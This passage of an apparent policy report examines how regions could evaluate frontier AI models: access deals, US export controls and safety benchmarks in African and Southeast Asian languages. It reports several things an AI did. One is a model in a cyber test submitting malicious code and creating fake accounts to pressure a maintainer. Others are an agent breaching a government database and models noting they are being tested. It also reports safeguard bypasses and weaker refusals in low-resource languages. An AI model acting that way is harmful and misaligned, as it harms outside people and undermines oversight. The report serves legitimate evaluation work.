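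An AI team could work in much the same way. When the British or Singaporean AI institute published a test result, two or three analysts could check which version of the model it had tested, whether the model's safeguards were on and which Caribbean banks or ministries used the model. They could then send every government the same short warning. Larger states can interpret results themselves, but Dominica, with about 70,000 people, may not have anyone to do it. If 15 states each did this work separately, they would spend $7.5 million a year on interpretation alone, based on the $0.5 million per state that the earlier cost model assumed for local work.

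A medicine company gives CARPHA a detailed file because it wants to sell its product, but an AI team would often have only a public report with the sensitive parts removed. A developer can also change a model without changing its name, so a finding could be out of date before the warning reached Roseau. The Caribbean team would therefore need a contact at each foreign institute who could answer questions quickly.

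### How the regions compare

The Nordic and Baltic countries already have a working system for shared evaluation, though its scope is narrower. EuroEval, which began as ScandEval at Denmark's Alexandra Institute, scores language models on public tests in the region's languages and has since expanded to other parts of Europe. Researchers run it without a treaty or any power over developers. A Faroese school could use its scores to find the model that writes Faroese best, but EuroEval doesn't test whether that model could break into the school's network.

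| Region | Shared body | Binding force | Technical staff | Tests actually run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | Binds developers directly | More than 40 people in the safety unit, most of them technical | Helped run a joint exercise; has announced no completed evaluation of its own |
| Africa | No evaluator; the African Union plans a safety centre | None over developers | No shared testing team | None by a continental body; Kenya has joined international exercises |
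| Southeast Asia | ASEAN AI SAFE, not yet formally opened | Voluntary | None known at the network; Singapore has a national team | None by the network; two Singapore-led challenges with neighbours |
| Latin America | Working group on AI ethics | Voluntary | No shared testing team; engineers work on Latam-GPT | No known joint test of a foreign frontier model |
| Caribbean | None for AI testing; CARPHA reviews medicines | CARPHA only recommends | No shared AI team | None known |
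| Nordic and Baltic | EuroEval, a research project | None | A small group of researchers | Public language tests of many models |

The EU has the most legal authority over developers, but Singapore and a Danish research institute, which have far less, have published more test results. A region that cannot pass binding laws can therefore still begin with tests, as long as they do not depend on a developer's cooperation.

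### The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI

Some governments want part of this work to happen globally. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, is a joint appeal led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The original list of supporters has leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, and the appeal remains open to others.

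Kenya and South Africa were the African signatories at launch. The Asian signatories were Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye, which lies partly in Europe. No Latin American or Caribbean leader signed at launch, but this does not show that the region opposes regulation. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for rules on AI at the United Nations the next day, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

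The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They do not say who would make the testing mandatory or what would happen to a company that refused. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution, without committing anyone to a budget or a date. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models crossed agreed capability thresholds.

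Support has grown outside the original group. In October, 420 scientists from more than 30 countries called for an international body that would also register every failure to control or contain a model, as CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) reports. France, Japan and Britain, which were not on the September list, signed the Paris Declaration in November, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the declaration, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", according to Government.nl, which gives them broad discretion to refuse. Governments and companies also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would immediately help a small team like the one suggested for the Caribbean.

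### What the United States objects to

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic came to the same meeting to ask governments for safeguards.

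The United States objects more to global authority over AI than to other countries learning how it works. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that Kratsios wanted countries to develop their own capacity and rules for understanding and using the technology. A regional evaluator that only tested models and advised its members could reasonably present itself as that kind of capacity. One that could keep an American model off the market would probably meet much more US resistance, even if its members described it the same way.

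China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against dividing countries into technological camps and urged countries to promote open-source models. Wider use of open models would make testing easier in regions that have no agreements with developers, but anyone could also download these models and remove their safeguards.

Joris de Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes three tracks of cooperation: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's own processes. Other countries have good reason not to rely on the US-China deal to handle incidents. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

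### When a global body would be enough

A global evaluator could replace regional testing for risks that are the same everywhere. For example, whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus depends little on where that person lives. One well-guarded laboratory could run such tests for everyone, so fewer people would see the dangerous material. It would need access to the leading American and Chinese models, its own technical staff, and a duty to give urgent findings to every member. A treaty could create the laboratory without American participation, but the laboratory would then have no direct authority over developers that operate only in the United States.

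A global body would still need regional partners for work that depends on local conditions, such as writing tests in Quechua or Khmer, finding out which regional payment systems are exposed, and warning ministries that do not follow technical reports from abroad.

South America already has a shared agency for nuclear inspection. Brazil and Argentina founded ABACC in 1991 to verify that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country's inspectors visit the other's facilities. Under an agreement in force since 1994, the International Atomic Energy Agency works alongside ABACC but draws its own conclusions. ABACC remained useful after the global agency became involved because each government had more confidence in a system that its own experts helped to run.

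Brazil could open its own nuclear plants to Argentina, but neither country can open an AI data centre in California. A regional AI evaluator would therefore depend on the global body for access to closed models, much more than ABACC depends on the atomic agency for access to reactors. It could prepare for that partnership now by testing open models and reporting the results in the format that the Paris signatories agree on. The evaluator's members would have those results even if the global body were never created.

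## Obtaining access to frontier models

A developer willing to let a regional evaluator test a closed model may still need its own government's permission. The European Union encountered this problem in 2026, when it spent months trying to get access to one American model for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency.

### What each level of access shows

| Level of access | What an evaluator can find out | What the developer will probably ask for |
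|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the model treats ordinary users and how well its safeguards hold | An ordinary account, plus permission for tests that break the usual terms of use |
| Early access to that product | The same, while the developer can still fix faults before launch | Named testers and secrecy until launch |
| A version without some or all safeguards | What the model could do for an attacker who got around them | Vetted staff, an isolated test network and records of every session |
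| Internal records | What the developer tested, what it found and what it left out | Limits on who may read or copy the documents |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and what it can do after further training | A guarded facility with no internet connection, if the developer agrees at all |

What evaluators learn depends on which version of a model they test. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. A ministry that wants to know whether local criminals could misuse the public product should test Fable. A central bank preparing for attackers with an equally capable model without safeguards would learn more from Mythos.

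When Fable's filters block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A test program that ignored the notice would record the older model's answers as Fable's.

Internal records suit a small team, because reading them takes expertise but no AI chips. They can include the model's full written reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. That reasoning may include a statement that the model is probably being tested. However, the evaluator has to trust that the developer has handed over everything relevant.

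Developers have good reason to ask for strict security. In July 2026, models in the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests acted against real people outside the exercise. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and the institute has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring. A developer can fairly expect a new team in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur to show how it would prevent similar incidents.

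### Europe asks for Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public and formed Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used it to find and fix them. Most of the early participants were American. Britain also got early access. Its AI Security Institute tested the model that month, and Bloomberg reported on 16 April that Anthropic planned to give British banks access within a week (*Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the institute had tested a newer version by mid-May.

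The EU had nothing comparable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states asked for access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and public services used. The Commission and Anthropic met four or five times. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that the talks had not yet led to access.

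OpenAI saw an opportunity, and on 11 May Politico reported that the company was offering the Commission a new model that could find and exploit cyber vulnerabilities. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British finance minister, led the talks for OpenAI and wrote to the Commission himself. The company also began contacting member states. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra by September. A region that is making no progress with one developer can therefore try its competitor, although testing OpenAI's model won't show what Anthropic's can do.

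Commission officials flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), published on 1 June. After this offer, the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access, according to a source in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The EU also had to set up a secure way of using Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Another region could save time by preparing its secure test environment before it asks for access.

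### The American export order

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A regional evaluator therefore could not have avoided the order by sending its staff to the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

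The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported.

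ENISA and Anthropic had already arranged to meet on 18 June, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the Commission confirmed the meeting would go ahead. But Anthropic could no longer decide on access alone, so Brussels also held talks with the White House. Britain asked Washington for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain's refusal fits Christakis's view in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate move against Europe, though the order would have blocked ENISA whatever the motive.

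The order probably delayed access that ENISA had been promised, since an ENISA official had said in early June that the agency did not yet have active access. Some reports, including *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), say instead that the order cut ENISA off. Constantin also reports that some early testers, such as the security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

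The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, but Anthropic was still coordinating with US officials on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Those officials therefore still influenced who could use the model after the formal controls ended.

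On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Anthropic had launched 5.1 on 1 September, nine days before the Commission's announcement.

Export controls clearly contributed to the delay, since Anthropic confirms the order, but they do not explain all of it. The Commission's confirmation came 101 days after the first report of the offer, and the controls were in force for 18 of those days. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, describes months of argument over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said how much of the remaining time was spent on that argument and how much on waiting for Washington.

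### Access for defence and access for supervision

ENISA wants access to Mythos so that it can protect European systems. It can use the model to find flaws in software that hospitals or power companies run, and get those flaws fixed. The AI Office, by contrast, needs access to judge whether Anthropic has assessed and reduced the model's risks. To do that, it must be able to test the safeguards, see the developer's records and be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

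ENISA's defensive access is therefore a poor substitute for supervision. If ENISA's contract restricts its use of the results, it may be unable to give them to the AI Office as evidence. The Commission has been able to demand access for an evaluation since 2 August, contrary to The Next Web's report on the offer, which said the AI Act could not compel an American company to share its most powerful model with regulators. The power to demand access may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, but the Commission publicly credited constructive collaboration and has not announced a formal demand for Mythos.

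Anthropic might also have resisted such a demand. A company could argue that a model it supplies only to a few partners, none of them in the EU, is not on the European market. A region writing its own law could prevent this dispute by covering any model that a developer supplies to a customer anywhere, if the developer sells other products in the region.

For defence, a region may need a frontier model's findings more than access to the model. If Mythos finds a flaw in software that Kenyan banks use, the banks mainly need a patch and a warning to install it. The region could ask the developer to send urgent warnings to its computer emergency team, which would take much less negotiation than access to Mythos. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already successfully using less sophisticated models to fix their own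 flaws. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that defenders who rely on a restricted model need to know that it will stay available.

### How the British and American institutes get access

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. After the June order, Anthropic also promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work alongside the government's testers, provide computing power and report serious ways around its safeguards. These commitments are voluntary, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had just shown that it could cut off access to a model worldwide.

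The British institute relies on goodwill and its reputation for useful work. The memoranda Britain signed with both companies in 2025 are not legally binding. The arrangement worked well for Fable 5, whose safeguards the institute helped test in the weeks before launch.

It then seems to have failed for Mythos 5.1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched the model without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations received it. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the site had not independently verified the story and that Anthropic had given no explanation. Techzine also cites an insider who said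 that the institute had not received the model. The report is probably correct, but the reason is unknown. Anthropic may have been worried about security after the July incident, or about the reaction in Washington.

On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep further models from the institute. If OpenAI did so, it soon reversed course, because in November it gave the institute pre-launch access to GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards. Voluntary access can apparently disappear and return within weeks, so Britain may not always have results for other regions to rely on.

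### What a region can bargain with

The main regions differ greatly in size and wealth. The figures below are rounded estimates for 2025.

| | European Union | ASEAN | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 450 million | 700 million | 1.5 billion |
| GDP | $21 trillion | $4 trillion | $3 trillion |
| GDP per person | $47,000 | $5,700 | $2,000 |
| People using generative AI | About a third of those aged 16 to 74 | No comparable regional figure | No comparable regional figure |

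ASEAN and the African Union together have nearly five times the EU's population but only a third of its GDP. Their strongest argument to developers is therefore future growth, which matters less to a company planning a launch next month.

*A legal duty with fines* works best where the developer earns a lot of money. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue could reach about $390 million. Suppose, for illustration, that it earned 15% of its revenue in the EU and 2% in Southeast Asia. Leaving the EU would cost it $1.95 billion in annual revenue, five times the fine, while leaving Southeast Asia would cost it $260 million, less than the fine. If a region provides less than 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue, the developer can lose less by leaving for a year than by paying the maximum fine. A smaller region should therefore set a fine that is painful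 but lower than the revenue the developer would lose by leaving.

Denying developers entry to the market is a stronger threat in theory, but it would also hurt the region's own businesses and students. Governments could limit that harm by applying the ban to only some customers, as has been suggested for UEMOA's banks.

*Public purchasing* is politically easier for governments, because no citizen loses a product. But a shared testing clause works only if the members buy enough for developers to want their business. A contract for all the schools in Indonesia would interest a developer far more than a pilot in one ministry in Vientiane.

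*Sites and power for data centres* could give governments leverage because AI companies need a great deal of both. The Malaysian state of Johor already has a large cluster of data centres. A government could offer land or a grid connection on the condition that the regional evaluator gets access to models. But the company that builds a data centre is often a cloud provider rather than the developer whose model the evaluator wants. Members would also have to agree not to undercut one another, since a developer that disliked Malaysia's terms could ask Thailand for better ones.

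*Local language expertise* is the easiest thing for a region to offer. A developer that wants customers who speak Khmer or Amharic has a commercial reason to learn where its model fails in those languages, but has few staff who can identify those failures. Offering this expertise could win a region early access to a public product, though probably not to a version without cyber safeguards.

An evaluator with a good reputation can also help a company persuade customers and officials that its model is safe. When Anthropic defended Fable's safeguards in June, it cited testing by American and British government bodies. But an evaluator eager to keep its access might start writing reports that please the company, so it should publish its scoring rules before it sees the results.

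### Would developers listen to a united region?

One argument for a joint request is that a developer can trust one team with a secret more easily than eleven. By asking together, ASEAN states would also represent 700 million people, in a market where developers are competing for new users. OpenAI's approach to the Commission shows that a company may want to be seen helping a large group of countries when its rival has not done so.

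But a developer can usually wait. On the assumptions above, three months without any sales in Southeast Asia would cost OpenAI about $65 million. Delaying a single new model would cost far less, because most customers would keep paying for the old one. With a restricted model such as Mythos, the developer has hardly any regional sales to lose. The EU had a rich market, an AI law and Commission officials willing to travel to California, yet it got access to Mythos about five months after Britain's institute did. Britain is a much smaller market, but its testing skill and existing relationship with Anthropic seem to have mattered more than market size.

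Developers will probably listen to a united region when it asks for something easy to provide, such as early access to a public product for tests in local languages. The region is much less likely to get the most dangerous models before release, and unity will not help if the US government objects. It should start with the easier request and use the results to show that its team is competent and can keep secrets.

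### Draft terms for a regional access agreement

The agreement could set out both what the region wants in the long run and what it would accept in the first year.

| Term | What to aim for | What to accept in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every new leading model and major update, including restricted ones | The developer's leading public model |
| Timing | Three weeks before launch | Launch day |
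| Depth | A version without safeguards for agreed risks, plus the developer's own test results | The public version, with permission for red-teaming |
| Secrecy | The developer may ask to remove trade secrets and dangerous details within ten days, but cannot change findings | The same |
| Sharing with members | Full report to cleared officials in every member state | Summary to every member state |
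| Urgent warnings | To all members within 24 hours | The same |
| Cost | Free use of the model for tests | A fixed discount |

The agreement should define "model" carefully, because a developer can give an evaluator Mythos 5 and launch Mythos 5.1 a few days later. It should cover any update that clearly improves performance on an agreed set of tests, whatever the developer calls it. The developer would have to tell the evaluator about such an update before launch, even if it did not provide access in time.

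Cost can also limit what an evaluator learns. According to The Next Web, Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos. At those prices, one attempt with a budget of 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. Ten attempts could cost as much as $125,000, so a small evaluator might be tempted to stop after two or three.

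Sharing reports among members will probably be the hardest term to negotiate. If each government had three cleared officials, 33 people in ASEAN could read a full report, and 165 in the African Union. A developer may reasonably think that 165 people cannot keep a report secret. The evaluator could keep the full report in a secure reading room and send members a shorter version that names the affected systems and the steps to take. The duty to warn all members should have no exception for commercial secrets, since a warning can usually describe the danger without explaining how to reproduce it.

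In return, the region should promise to accept security inspections, keep a list of everyone who uses the model, and report any escape from the test environment to the developer within hours. It should also promise to keep staff who work on purchasing or industrial policy away from the developer's files. The EU and its Joint Research Centre are building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. Other regions could ask to see its design before paying for their own.

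Finally, the agreement should set out what happens if a foreign government blocks access. The developer cannot promise to disobey its own government, but it can promise to tell the evaluator the same day, unless the law forbids this, and to let the evaluator keep its existing results. It could also support an export licence application for named testers. If the order lasted more than a month, the developer could provide the best of its models that the order did not cover, which is what some early users of Mythos Preview had in June.

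## Building shared tests in African and Southeast Asian languages

Testing a public model in Hausa or Khmer requires well-written questions and people who can judge the answers, but no special agreement with the model's developer. Developers do most of their safety work in English, and it is often less effective in other languages. Recent measurements suggest that this gap is small in the best models but still wide in many cheaper or older ones, which a small ministry may be more likely to use.

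### Why English results may not hold in other languages

Language models learn mostly from web text, and little of it is in most African languages. FineWeb-2 is a large collection of non-English web pages that developers use for training. African languages account for less than 0.5% of its documents and Russian alone for 13.3%, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). Models are also less capable in these languages. Across seven tasks, including mathematics and translation, GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in 14 African languages. Gemma 3, a smaller open model, fell from 79.5 to 52.6.

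Some scripts make the problem worse. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models split Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION model did. A model then fits less text in these languages into its context window and learns less from the same amount of training. Tests in Khmer may also cost more, because developers usually charge by the token.

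A 2023 study found that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests more readily in languages such as Zulu than in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found the same pattern in several older models. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, and three open models never refused a Yoruba prompt. But many of the answers did little harm, because the models had barely understood the prompts.

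In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly. They wrote or adapted 986 prompts for each of seven African languages and sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers, which neither refused nor helped. The table gives the averages for harmful requests.

| Answer | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
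| Harmful | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Off-target | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, refusals fell by 15 points, but harmful answers rose by less than two. The results varied widely among the 16 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, gave harmful answers to 13.9% of the requests in English and 32.6% in the African languages. For the larger Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 10.9% in English to 7.5% in the African languages.

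Off-target answers offer poor protection, because they may disappear as models improve. On one set of Amharic prompts, Grok-3 gave off-target answers about half the time and harmful ones 13.1% of the time. Its successor, Grok-4.3, understood Amharic better and gave fewer off-target answers (27.4%) but more harmful ones (18.4%).

The most recent study, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), tested models in ten African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for handling risk in those languages and 98.8 in English. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 68.5 and 87.5, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. GPT-5.6 Luna's score may be slightly too high because the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same company and generation. Even so, its two-point gap between English and the African languages is far smaller than older models' gaps.

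In Southeast Asia, most of the evidence concerns safety filters, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found that filters and models used as filters scored five to six points lower in seven of the region's languages than in English, on a 100-point scale. Scores were lowest in Burmese and Tamil.

Local knowledge was a bigger problem than language. The filters scored about 36 points lower on requests involving local taboos than on general ones, even when both were in English. Part of that drop may come from the scoring method, which tends to give lower scores when a set contains fewer harmful items. But TukaBench found a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to about 3% of prompts translated from an American test and about 11% of prompts adapted to African settings. In English, adapting the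 prompts raised the figure from 1% to 7%. A translated English test can therefore miss problems that local people would think to ask about.

### Why automated judges need checking

An automated judge may have the same trouble with a language as the model it scores. Singapore also found this problem in its joint exercises with other institutes.

For TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages label 250 answers, then compared the majority label with an AI judge's. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority 79.8% of the time in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. Across all six languages, it agreed 65.1% of the time. The newer Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 did only slightly better, at 69.5% and 68.2%.

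The human labels also show why an evaluator should report all three kinds of answer. People judged 21.6% of the Amharic answers harmful, compared with 29.2% of the Swahili ones, but the models also refused far fewer requests in Amharic (15.2%) than in Swahili (61.6%). Most of the Amharic answers were off-target, so the lower rate of harmful answers doesn't necessarily mean that the models were safer in Amharic.

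### The tests that already exist

African and Southeast Asian researchers have built many more tests of models' abilities, such as solving a maths problem in Hausa, than of their safety. A safety test might check whether a model refuses to help a Hausa-speaking scammer, or whether a filter catches the request.

The broadest collection of tests in African languages is *AfroBench* (2023), which combines 22 datasets in 64 languages and has a public leaderboard. *IrokoBench* (2024) is narrower and uses human translations of English tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. Much of this work comes from members of Masakhane, a community of researchers who build datasets and language tools for African languages. Its members also led AfriGuard.

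Southeast Asia has a similar community project, SEACrowd, which collects datasets from across the region and has tested models in 36 of its languages. The main leaderboard is SEA-HELM, run by AI Singapore. Native speakers helped to plan and build it, partly because machine translation misses cultural detail (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025, *SEA-HELM*). The first version covered five languages, and its only safety task was recognising toxic text. SEA-HELM now covers seven languages, runs each model eight times to even out chance differences and includes SEA-SafeguardBench.

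Scores on SEA-HELM still vary widely by language. In September 2026 the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model scored 73.1 in Indonesian and 31.4 in Burmese. The Nvidia model it was built from scored only 5.0 in Burmese. AI Singapore develops both SEA-LION and the test, so the comparison needs an outside check.

| Test | What it measures | Languages, besides English | Size | Who wrote the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
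| AfroBench | Ability | 64 African | 22 datasets | Mostly earlier projects |
| IrokoBench | Ability | 17 African | About 1,350 items per language | Human translators, from English tests |
| SEA-HELM | Mainly ability | 7 Southeast Asian | More than 20 datasets | Native speakers and earlier projects |
| UbuntuGuard | Safety filters | 10 African | 2,307 items | AI, from African experts' questions |
| TukaBench | Refusals | 7 African | 986 prompts per language | People, partly from an American test |
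| AfriGuard | Refusals and filters | 10 African | About 2,000 prompts per language | AI, with checks by native speakers |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | Safety filters | 7 Southeast Asian | 21,640 prompts and answers | People and AI, with checks by native speakers |

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) began with questions from 155 African professionals, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. The researchers used AI to turn these into safety rules and conversations, then machine-translated them. One of the best filters, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, scored 97.3 when everything was in English and 78.3 when both the rules and the conversations were in African languages. Poor translation could account for some of that drop. The researchers discarded all of their Tumbuka material and about three-quarters of the Igbo test items because they were so badly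 translated.

The three African safety tests cover only 14 languages between them, counting Twi as a form of Akan. All three include Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, and none of their main sets includes Somali, Lingala or Kinyarwanda. A coordinating body could help just by asking the next team to choose different languages.

Khmer and Lao are the obvious gaps in Southeast Asia. Tasawong and colleagues could not find anyone who met their requirements for checking items in either language, and *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard* (Ngui, 2025) invited outside contributions in both. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested filters with a much larger safety set of about 266,000 prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, but Tasawong and colleagues class that set among the tests that rely mainly on translated English data. The people from Cambodia and Laos who took part in Singapore's 2026 red-teaming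 challenge would be good candidates to write better prompts.

### How to build one shared test

Suppose five African governments want a safety test with 500 items in each of ten languages. They would first agree on which risks to test, perhaps mobile-money fraud, false medical advice, election lies and incitement to ethnic violence. AfriGuard's list of ten risk categories would be a sensible starting point, since it combines developers' usage policies with advice from experts on AI governance in Africa.

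Choosing the languages is harder. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* ranks languages by the available data, how well models already perform in them, the number of speakers and whether a country that uses the language has a national AI policy. The ranking is a reasonable guide to where a test would be easy to build, but it favours languages that developers already serve fairly well, and people who speak the others may face weaker safeguards. The governments could choose seven widely spoken languages from the top of the list and reserve three places for neglected languages spoken in more than one country, such as Somali and Lingala.

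Local writers should then create the items in pairs of one harmful and one harmless request about the same situation. One might ask for a message that tricks a customer into revealing a mobile-money PIN, and the other how to recognise such a message. A model that refuses both would be of little use. In TukaBench, GPT-5.2 refused 72% of the harmless English requests that resembled harmful ones. Each writer should also produce an English version, so that evaluators can separate the effect of the language from that of the subject.

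Two other speakers would check that every item is worded naturally and that the request is harmful. For Swahili, one checker could be Kenyan and the other Tanzanian, because laws and customs differ between the two countries. Checkers will still disagree about some items, as they did in SEA-SafeguardBench over whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. The researchers added a "sensitive" label for such cases. A regional test could use the same label and let each government decide how a model should respond to those items.

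The governments should publish perhaps 100 items per language and keep the other 400 secret. The public items let developers see what the test is like, and the secret ones show whether a model has improved or only learned the published answers. AfriGuard and TukaBench are openly available, so future models may well train on them. Before testing a closed model, the evaluator should ask its developer to agree not to store the secret prompts or train on them.

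Before relying on an automated judge, the evaluator should compare its scores with people's scores in every language. Fifty answers per language would be too few. If the judge agreed with people on 80% of them, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. With 200 answers, the range would narrow to about 74% to 86%. In languages where agreement is low, the evaluator should have people score a sample of the answers and report their result instead of the judge's.

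The test also has a margin of error. With 250 harmful items in a language, a measured refusal rate of 80% could be off by about five points either way, so a two-point gap between Hausa and Igbo would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Finally, the team should replace about a fifth of the items every year and run the test on each important new model. AfriGuard came out in October 2026, but the newest OpenAI models in its results are from the GPT-5.6 family, which GPT-6 had already replaced as the company's best. A standing team could publish results for a new model within days of its launch.

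### An illustrative budget

The budget below assumes that writers, checkers and raters all earn $18 an hour, the rate that Tasawong and colleagues paid. The other figures are rough assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5,000 items, 15 minutes each | $22,500 |
| Checking | Two people per item, 5 minutes each ($1.50 per check) | $15,000 |
| Comparing the judge with people | 200 answers per language, three raters, 2 minutes each | $3,600 |
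| Coordination | One part-time lead per language, $2,000 each | $20,000 |
| Engineering | One engineer for six months | $40,000 |
| Running and judging | 400,000 answers at 2 cents each | $8,000 |
| Total | | $109,100 |

The 400,000 answers come from running five models eight times on every item, in both the local language and English. An eleventh language would add only about $7,000, because the engineer's work would cover it too. In later years, replacing a fifth of the items and repeating the comparison and the test runs would cost about $19,000, plus staff time.

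A group could spend less on checking. Akinode and colleagues paid translators $0.50 per prompt to correct machine translations. At that rate the 10,000 checks would cost $5,000, but a checker paid $18 an hour would have 100 seconds for each one. That may be enough time to spot a clumsy sentence, but probably not to decide whether a Wolof joke about a politician could provoke violence.

As with the cheap task in the earlier cost model, formal cooperation could easily cost more than building the test. If each of the five governments spent $200,000 a year on coordination, together they would spend about nine times as much on it as on the test. They would do better to agree on the risks and the rules for secrecy, then leave the work to a research community such as Masakhane, which already has contacts in many countries.

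### Why regions often start here, and what they leave untested

Segun and colleagues included tests in more than 25 African languages in their plan for the continent, and such tests are a good place to start. Evaluators can run them on public products and open models, so a developer that refuses to cooperate cannot easily stop the work. Countries that share a language can also share tests. A Hausa test built in Nigeria would be useful in Niger and Ghana, and a Malay test could serve Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore. Foreign institutes have few people who could do this work for African and Southeast Asian states.

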